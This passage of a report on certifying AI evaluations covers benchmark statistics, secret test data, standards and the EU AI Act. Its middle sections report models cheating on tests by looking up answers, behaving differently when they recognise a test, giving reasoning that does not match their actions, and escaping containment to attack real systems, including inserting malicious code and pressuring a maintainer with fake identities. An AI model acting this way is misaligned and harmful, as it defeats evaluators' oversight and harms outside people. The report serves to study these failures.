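Fitting this equation produces an estimate of each question's difficulty and each model's ability. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, well-specified mixed models gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, since the number of questions is the same. The version above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them.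 A benchmark made up of trivial and nearly impossible questions would violate the first assumption, and a model trained heavily on chemistry might violate the second. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions with the fitted model, and they should do so before relying on the narrower interval.

CAISI already uses a closely related equation from item response theory, a method developed for human exams. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it estimated abilities and difficulties together from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. NIST describes a similar approach in the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3. The method can save money by estimating missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in one cyber benchmark and estimated its full score, 32%, from those. But CAISI's later table of results gives that score without a margin of error, unlike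 the scores around it.

Thirty-five models is a small sample by the standards of human exams. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Some traditional fitting methods became impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A certifier that relies on such estimates should run a similar simulation for its own set of models.

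Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for even scarcer data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It combines mixed models with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states a range of plausible values before seeing the data. An AI model's results in one area inform the estimate in a related area, a technique called partial pooling. With so few results, the starting assumptions can strongly affect the estimate, so a company and a regulator who choose different assumptions could reach different conclusions from the same runs. A standard that allows HiBayES should fix those assumptions before testing begins.

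### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by √n, gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalised accuracy, though running more trials of each question made the estimate more precise. NIST also observes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could then truthfully say that its model did better on a test without giving buyers firm evidence that it would do better on another.

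The estimates of question difficulty showed that chemistry was particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models, although the undergraduate ones varied the most. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a certifier that wants a harder test for AI has to try the questions on models first, because asking experts for harder questions isn't enough.

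BIG-Bench Hard shows why it helps to separate B from W. A set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about simple tables and a task about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question (lower W), but their success varied more between questions (higher B). Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the table score less, so a tester with money left over should spend it on more questions for that task.

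### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals describe chance variation in the model's answers or in the draw of questions. They don't show whether the test measures the right ability, a question that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* puts before the statistics. For example, on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was around two months old. CAISI's own suite, which the centre had committed to in advance, put it about eight months behind the leading American models. On CAISI's scale it scored 800 ± 28, against 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6. Whether the model appeared to trail Opus 4.6 depended on the choice of benchmarks, and neither margin accounts for that choice.

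Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training, can make a misleading score look more precise. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score on 198 questions from 80% to 95%. If the model answers each question once, the interval for generalised accuracy shrinks from ±5.6 to ±3.0 percentage points, because results vary less when nearly every answer is right.

The way a tester runs a model may also make it perform below its ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer recommends, while the standard errors on those benchmarks were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Costa notes that a fixed computing budget can change how systems rank. In the invented case, a thousand more runs under the ten-minute limit would make the laboratory's score more precise, but it would still be too low.

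## Secret test data and models that recognise tests

A model may have already seen the test questions, and a margin of error doesn't account for this. Such contamination often happens by accident. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions appear in research papers, code repositories and forum posts that discuss the answers. A developer can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations often get through. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately, and an outsider who sees only the score couldn't distinguish this from accidental contamination.

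Contamination usually raises a score, but in a test of dangerous abilities it can also lower the score, because the company wants a low one. If the company in the invented case had a copy of the 100 cyberattack tasks, it could train its model to refuse exactly those tasks. The model would then score close to zero but might still be able to break into a hospital's network.

Testing bodies limit both problems with sequestered data, which is test data that they keep from model developers. Secret questions can also expose contamination in a public benchmark. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 public questions right and 78% of 200 secret ones, with one run of each. The variances of the two scores add up, so the margin of error for the difference is:

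1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.071

The gap is therefore 12 ± 7.1 percentage points, which is too large to explain by chance. But the secret questions might be harder. To check, the tester can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the public questions were published. If the older model does equally well on both, contamination is the more likely explanation.

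### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testing service based on sequestered data. Data providers, which could include genomics laboratories, submit a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI models.

NIST then runs each model on data its developer has never seen (blind testing). It uses the same metric for every model on a given task and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Each entry lists the dataset, task, model, metric and score, along with a measure of the score's uncertainty. The data provider learns how well leading models handle its problem without having to organise an evaluation, and the developer learns how its model compares with others.

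The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They don't measure dangerous abilities, so AITE can't yet help the health ministry with its decision about cyberattacks.

In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) plans four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of extra tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners.
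2. It accepts a small number more, to widen the range of subjects and types of data.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scaling up.
4. Growth continues, and NIST adapts the programme to new needs.

NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and a fully automated process. But the road map gives no dates for the phases, whose scope and timing depend on capacity and outside interest. While capacity is short, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, and will put models in a queue.

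NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests and results from one model, so its leaderboard could not yet be used to compare models. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026, but no further results appear to have come out by early December.

Even a full leaderboard would need careful reading. NIST warns in its FAQ that results on the current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping the test data secret prevents leaks from inflating scores, but a model that does well on one laboratory's images may do badly on images from a different microscope. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay out.

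### The cost of secrecy

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Researchers found the grading errors in τ-bench because they could examine its tasks. If a secret benchmark had the same errors, only the testing body and the people who supplied the data could notice them. The problem is worse with classified government benchmarks, which even most outside experts can't see. A testing body can reduce the problem by showing the questions to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

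NIST treats the data and models in AITE as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that isn't classified. That protects them in storage, but testers still have to give the questions to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions go there too, and the tester has to trust the company not to keep them. The company could instead give the tester a copy of the model, but it may consider that a bigger risk than a leaked benchmark. Questions may also have leaked before testing starts, for instance if an AI company paid for the benchmark and received a copy.

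Scores also reveal a little about secret questions, and a company can mislead buyers without seeing any of the questions if it submits many versions of a model and advertises only the best score. If it submits 20 equally good versions, and each score has an independent error with a standard error of two points, the best score will on average be about 3.7 points above the versions' true accuracy. The testing body can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing every score.

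At $2,000 a task, the figure used in the previous section, a body that replaces a quarter of a 200-task benchmark each year would spend $100,000 annually on writing and checking alone. AITE passes some of this cost to the data providers, which suits a small budget but means that NIST will depend on them for replacements when a dataset leaks or becomes too easy.

### Agents that cheat

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers during the test. Agents can often run code or search the web, so they may be able to look up a published solution or interfere with the scoring software. According to NIST, CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

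CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule. NIST explains that the model's intent doesn't matter for validity, because a solution the evaluator didn't intend can make the test measure the wrong thing. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

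NIST also collected findings from other testers. Scale AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that could be passed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

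UK AISI found no such link with capability when it examined its own cyber tests in July 2026. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate varied by model and seemed to reflect how its developer had trained it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published rates include 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the impossible benchmarks could only be passed by cheating, whereas most of AISI's tasks had an honest solution.

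AISI used another language model to search the transcripts for cheating. That model may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds. Asking the tested models about their behaviour worked poorly, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often hadn't mentioned it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. AISI's staff therefore also read transcripts themselves before publishing capability results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any of those results.

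When a reviewer finds that a model cheated, the tester still doesn't know what it would have scored without cheating. Suppose the company's next model solves 22 of the 100 cyber tasks, above the threshold of 20, and a reviewer finds that it looked up the answers to eight of them. Counting those eight as failures gives 14, but the model might have solved some of them unaided. Its real score is somewhere between 14 and 22, and the tester has to close the loophole and rerun the eight tasks to find it. The tester may not have time for this just before a release. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

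CAISI recommends that evaluators design tasks without loopholes, state clear rules in the prompt and review transcripts. It also wants each benchmark to have standard rules on what agents may use, so that one laboratory doesn't allow web searches that another treats as cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random test example and a random real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Those models are well over a year old,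 so current ones may do better.

AISI calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its research on whether models sabotage safety work, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Such a model won't necessarily behave better, and reading its reasoning may not reveal whether its behaviour has changed. In cases where a model continued sabotage that its earlier reasoning had discussed, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its outward account 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models.

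Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

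Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to have believed they were attacking simulated targets, but later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw single pieces of evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task.

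Anthropic then replayed the scenario in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. Each time the newer models behaved harmfully, they had first correctly stated that the setting was simulated. A tester can't tell from this how often they would do the same on the real internet. The rate could be near zero if the models behaved harmfully because they believed the setting was simulated, or close to 30% if their statements were excuses.

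### Volkswagen's test mode

For years before regulators found out, Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests. Laboratories measured the exhaust with the car's driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers knew the schedule and wrote the software to monitor the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the laboratory test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

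The first strong evidence in the United States came from tests of three diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid a team at West Virginia University to fit the cars with portable measuring equipment and drive them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

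Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval from its new diesel models, the company admitted that it had installed test-detecting software. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 480,000 in the United States.

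The official approval system missed it because regulators checked whether cars passed a known procedure, and these cars did. In the United States, carmakers ran most of the tests themselves, and spot checks by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same laboratory procedure. In Europe, a national authority could approve a model for the whole EU, and carmakers paid the firms that carried out the tests. The European Commission's own researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than the limits allowed. But officials already knew that the laboratory cycle was gentler than real driving, so they had an innocent explanation for the gap.

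The EPA responded by telling carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions to look for such software. The EU made on-road testing part of approval for new car models from September 2017. A tester drives the car with portable equipment on a route that must meet rules on speed and distance but isn't fixed in advance. At first, new diesels could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, which was 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The EU later cut this factor to 1.43.

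The comparison with AI holds where a developer knows a fixed test and the test looks different from real use. A company that trained its model to refuse 100 leaked tasks would be doing much the same as Volkswagen, because the certificate would accurately describe behaviour that users never see. AI testers can use the same remedy, varying the conditions without notice and measuring how much the results change.

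The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent, because the company's engineers designed the deception. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. An AI model may come to behave differently in tests as a side effect of training, without anyone planning it, and even its developer may not know. There may be no memo or code written for that purpose. A certifier that had to prove deliberate cheating would therefore miss many of the cases that matter, and would do better to fail a model for the difference in behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

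Measurement is also harder for AI models than for cars. A technician can safely measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions on an ordinary drive, and these are the same gases measured in the laboratory. The equivalent test of the cyber model would require an attack on a working hospital.

### Keeping the test contained

UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, when it gave AI agents access to the open internet to make its cyber tests more realistic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

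In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

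Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. An ordinary margin of error isn't appropriate for that rate, because the runs weren't independent. The agents had access to the open internet, where one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

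The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. They stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran, so they had relied on general security monitoring. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that they could succeed only by going outside the test. This doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had everything they needed.

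AISI had some warning. In its study of cheating, published on 21 July, it described another test that a configuration error had made impossible, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI made those systems more secure afterwards, but kept open internet access in its cyber tests. In its incident report, it acknowledges that it had not revisited the risks of that access quickly enough as models became more capable.

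AISI's researchers later replayed the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. In the same investigation, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

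After the incident, AISI, one of the few public bodies able to run such tests, paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. It tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reviewed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier incidents. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents, from January 2026. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them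 to classify the setting as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

Governments have begun to write guidance on containment. NIST lists guidance from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warned against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards to keep a model within bounds. It tells testers to limit an agent's permissions, use login credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

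These controls make testing safer but can also make it less realistic. An agent that can't reach the internet can't download the tools a real attacker would use, and it may recognise the test from the missing connection. A laboratory can copy the necessary websites and tools into a closed network, but it then has to pay to build and update the copy.

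## From written standard to certificate

A certificate depends on a chain of documents and organisations. Someone writes a standard that sets out what a product must do, and someone turns each requirement into a test method. A laboratory runs the tests, and a certifier uses the results to decide whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent. The buyer sees only the certificate, so a flaw in any earlier step is hard to notice.

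Three international standards, published by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, set the rules for the organisations in this chain.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff and keep records that would let someone repeat the test. The laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and validate any method it designed itself. For a published standard method, it only has to show that it can carry the method out properly. If it reports a pass or fail, it must also state its decision rule, which is how it allows for uncertainty. In the invented case, the laboratory would need a rule for the 25-task test, where the interval spanned the threshold.

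ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products, processes and services. A certifier can't design or sell the products it certifies, or advise their makers on how to pass. Someone who took no part in the evaluation has to make the final decision. Clients must report changes that could affect compliance. If a product stops complying, the certifier has to act, withdrawing the certificate if necessary.

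ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, which must not offer the services they accredit. Their assessors watch laboratories and certifiers at work and reassess them at least every five years. Each accreditation has a scope, so a laboratory accredited to test encryption can't claim that accreditation for its AI tests. Accreditation bodies also review one another, which helps buyers in one country trust a certificate from another.

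### How a cryptographic module gets its certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security already run such a chain, the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive data, so vendors who want to sell to them need the certificate. NIST calls the result a validation, but it is certification in terms of the four jobs described at the start, because the certificate covers a product rather than a test.

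One product in the process is the Go Cryptographic Module, which contains encryption code for the programming language Go. The module, whose vendor is the company Geomys, has to meet the FIPS 140-3 standard.

A vendor like Geomys first hires a private laboratory accredited by NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme. NIST's *IUT List*, a public register of modules under test, warns that at this stage the programme's staff don't have detailed information about a module or know when its test report will arrive. The entries include computer chips and a cockpit voice recorder.

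The laboratory then runs the tests. *Cryptographic Testing*, a page from the testing laboratory atsec, explains that a laboratory must first check whether the module implements its algorithms correctly. NIST supplies inputs and compares the module's outputs with the correct answers. A source of random numbers has no correct answers, so the laboratory analyses how unpredictable the source is and documents the result. The laboratory also examines the design and code, and checks, for example, that the module tests itself and stops working if a self-test fails.

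Next, the laboratory sends its report to a small government team, which checks whether the evidence supports the findings. The queue can be long, and the reviewers may raise points that the laboratory has to answer. In August 2026, for example, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* listed the Go module under "Comment Resolution - Lab", meaning that the laboratory still had to respond to the reviewers. Once the reviewers are satisfied with the answers, they issue a certificate for the version that the laboratory tested.

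This arrangement lets a few officials oversee a large market, because they read reports instead of running tests. It also concentrates a lot of responsibility in NIST, which writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and, with its Canadian partner, issues the certificates. The laboratories check only whether a product follows the standard, so certified products will share any weakness in it.

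### What AI evaluations would need first

The module programme relies on a stable specification, repeatable tests and a clear pass mark. FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, dates from 2001, and NIST accepted new modules under it until March 2022, so laboratories had two decades to learn how to apply it. Many of the tests are easy to repeat. Every correct implementation of SHA-256, a function that turns a message into a short fingerprint, gives the same 256 bits for the same message, and an implementation fails the test if even one bit is wrong.

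AI models often change within weeks of testing. Cryptographic products change too, and when a vendor fixes a security flaw, the certificate still covers only the old version. An agency may then have to choose between certified code with a known flaw and uncertified code without it. But the vendor can usually show which lines it changed, so the laboratory can concentrate on those. Further training of an AI model, by contrast, may change billions of numerical weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from them which behaviours have changed. The certifier would have to repeat most of the evaluation. At a minimum, an AI standard would need to list the changes that end a certificate, such as new weights, new tools or weaker safeguards.

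Repeatability is a problem because results depend on the test set-up. Accreditors often compare laboratories by having them test the same item. If a model has a 12% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two laboratories using the same set-up should get scores within about nine points of each other 95% of the time. In the invented case, the laboratory got 12, and a better-equipped one might have got 35. A standard could close that gap by allowing ten minutes per task and no debugging tools. Both laboratories would then get similar scores, but the scores would be a poor guide to what real attackers could do. A more realistic set-up would include the attackers' current tools, but the committee would have to revise the standard whenever those tools improved.

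Pass marks are harder still, because much of the disagreement is about what to require rather than how to measure it. The threshold of 20 tasks came from the company's policy, and a hospital might want 5. Even for narrow systems, the right pass mark depends on which errors matter more. Suppose one face-recognition gate lets in 1 stranger in 1,000 and turns away 1 employee in 20, while another lets in 1 stranger in 100 and turns away 1 employee in 200. A bank would probably choose the first for its vault and the second for its staff canteen.

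Certification is therefore most plausible for systems like that gate, which have a fixed version, a known task and a buyer who can say which errors are tolerable. A formal certificate looks premature for tests of whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack, because all three are missing.

### Certifying the company instead

Supporters of certification can reply that certifiers could start with a company's management, which changes more slowly than its models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, makes this possible. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that the company does all this. The requirements don't depend on any benchmark, so a new model doesn't make the certificate obsolete.

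Such an audit can be useful. If the company had been required to explain in writing why it accepted a ten-minute limit, someone might have questioned the limit. But the auditor reads records and interviews staff, and doesn't measure what the models can do. The company could document the limit, have a manager approve it and keep its certificate, even though the score of 12 was still far too low.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In January 2026, one of its models gained unauthorised access to a real system during a cyber exercise (one of the four incidents described in the previous section). The certificate covered the management system and not the containment of each test, so the incident doesn't mean the auditor made a mistake. But a buyer would have been wrong to read the certificate as evidence that Anthropic's tests were securely contained.

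### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets out most of this chain in law for high-risk AI systems. These include software used in hiring and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which JTC 21 drafts at the Commission's request. A company that follows a listed standard gets the legal presumption mentioned earlier, the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the product has to show what is wrong with it.

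Many high-risk systems never need an outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own product, signs a declaration and puts it on the market. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a notified body. Even then, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can assess itself. AI in a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

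Missing standards therefore affect who checks a system as well as what they check. Without standards, the provider of a biometric system generally must use a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has a similar rule for manufacturers whose product law lets them skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. They can skip it only if they also follow standards or official common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

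The notified bodies aren't fully ready either. The Omnibus temporarily lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess AI in those products, if their earlier approval covered matters such as independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Each designation will include codes for the products and types of AI that the body is competent to assess.

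The European Commission's *Article 15* is the closest the Act comes to certifying benchmarks. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't define "appropriate". The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks with the help of organisations such as metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities.

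Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, links this task to EU law on measuring instruments, which covers shop scales and petrol pumps. That law sets maximum errors for the instruments and requires an assessment before they go on sale, but Article 15 requires nothing comparable for benchmarks. A company can declare 94% accuracy on a poor benchmark, and a buyer has no official assessment of the benchmark to consult.

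### Late standards and later deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to a Council of the EU presentation, a new request in 2025 extended it to August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the extended deadline as August 2025. Most of the standards missed both dates.

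Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, attributed the delay to the complexity of the standards, the standards organisations' limited resources and an already tight timetable. JTC 21 has to build consensus among an unusually large and varied membership. Existing international work also didn't cover some parts of the Act, so the committee couldn't adopt a text for them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced what they called an exceptional and temporary shortcut. National members and other interested parties can still comment on a draft during the enquiry, but if the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the draft without a formal vote. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but CEN and CENELEC may publish a draft with faults that people have already found during the enquiry.

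The Commission can still stop such a text from gaining legal effect. According to its *General FAQ*, it reviews the substance of each standard before submitting it for listing in the Official Journal. A non-governmental organisation had complained that the process wasn't transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and called the Commission's review meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open.

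By October 2026, only one of the requested standards had reached the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it took effect. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management system, including how the company documents and controls its work over a product's life, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to FIPS 140-3. A company that follows it is presumed to comply on quality management, but not on the accuracy of its product. The other standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development.

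The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The postponement will have effects beyond those dates. If a company lawfully puts even one unit of a type of system on the market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that type without extra certification until it significantly changes the design. A company that expects trouble with the new rules has a reason to launch early and change the design as little as possible.

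### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the start of standard-writing. Under a pilot project announced in March 2025, it writes "zero drafts", which are proposals for standards prepared before any standards committee begins work. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, turns the outline into a full draft and revises it in public. People who cannot spend years on a committee can comment by email. NIST then submits the draft to a private standards organisation, whose members still have to agree on a final version and are expected by NIST to change the text.

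The pilot hasn't been especially fast. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that the first full draft was released in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. That draft covers what developers should publish about their models and datasets. The other planned draft, on testing, was still an outline at the end of that month, although NIST (2025) had asked for comments on it by September 2025.

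The testing draft will be a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and it won't focus on specific test methods. That should make it easier for a committee to accept, and it could give testers a common vocabulary. But two laboratories could follow it and run completely different cyber tests, so a certifier would still need a second document with the tasks, the set-up and the pass mark.

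### Evaluation without a standard

None of the European standards in preparation would cover the model in the invented case, because it is a general-purpose model. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for such models as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers providers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

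*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate the riskiest models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and they give evaluators much more than the voluntary access that the American and British institutes rely on:

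- Evaluators can get the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, with at least as much access as the provider's own employees.
- The Commission can make the provider switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, so secret questions are less likely to leak to the developer.
- When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The tested company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the appointment.
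- In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

These powers deal with access, but evaluators still have to choose the tasks, the time limits and the threshold. Without an agreed standard, a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its annual sales would have good reason to dispute each choice.

The first major case may concern the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission had only asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research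 and both happened during testing.

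## How a weak random number generator became a US standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-documented case of a weak standard passing its flaw on to certified products. The NSA supplied this random number generator, and NIST standardised it in June 2006. ("DRBG" stands for "deterministic random bit generator".) Some people involved in drafting the standard already knew that the generator's output was slightly biased and that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key to it. NIST didn't tell people to stop using it until September 2013. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) reported on what had gone wrong.

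### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption software protects a message with a key, a long random number. An attacker guessing a 128-bit key faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but one who can predict the generator that produced the key doesn't have to guess. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, an overview by cryptographers who studied the algorithm, explains that such an attacker can read encrypted messages and forge authenticated ones.

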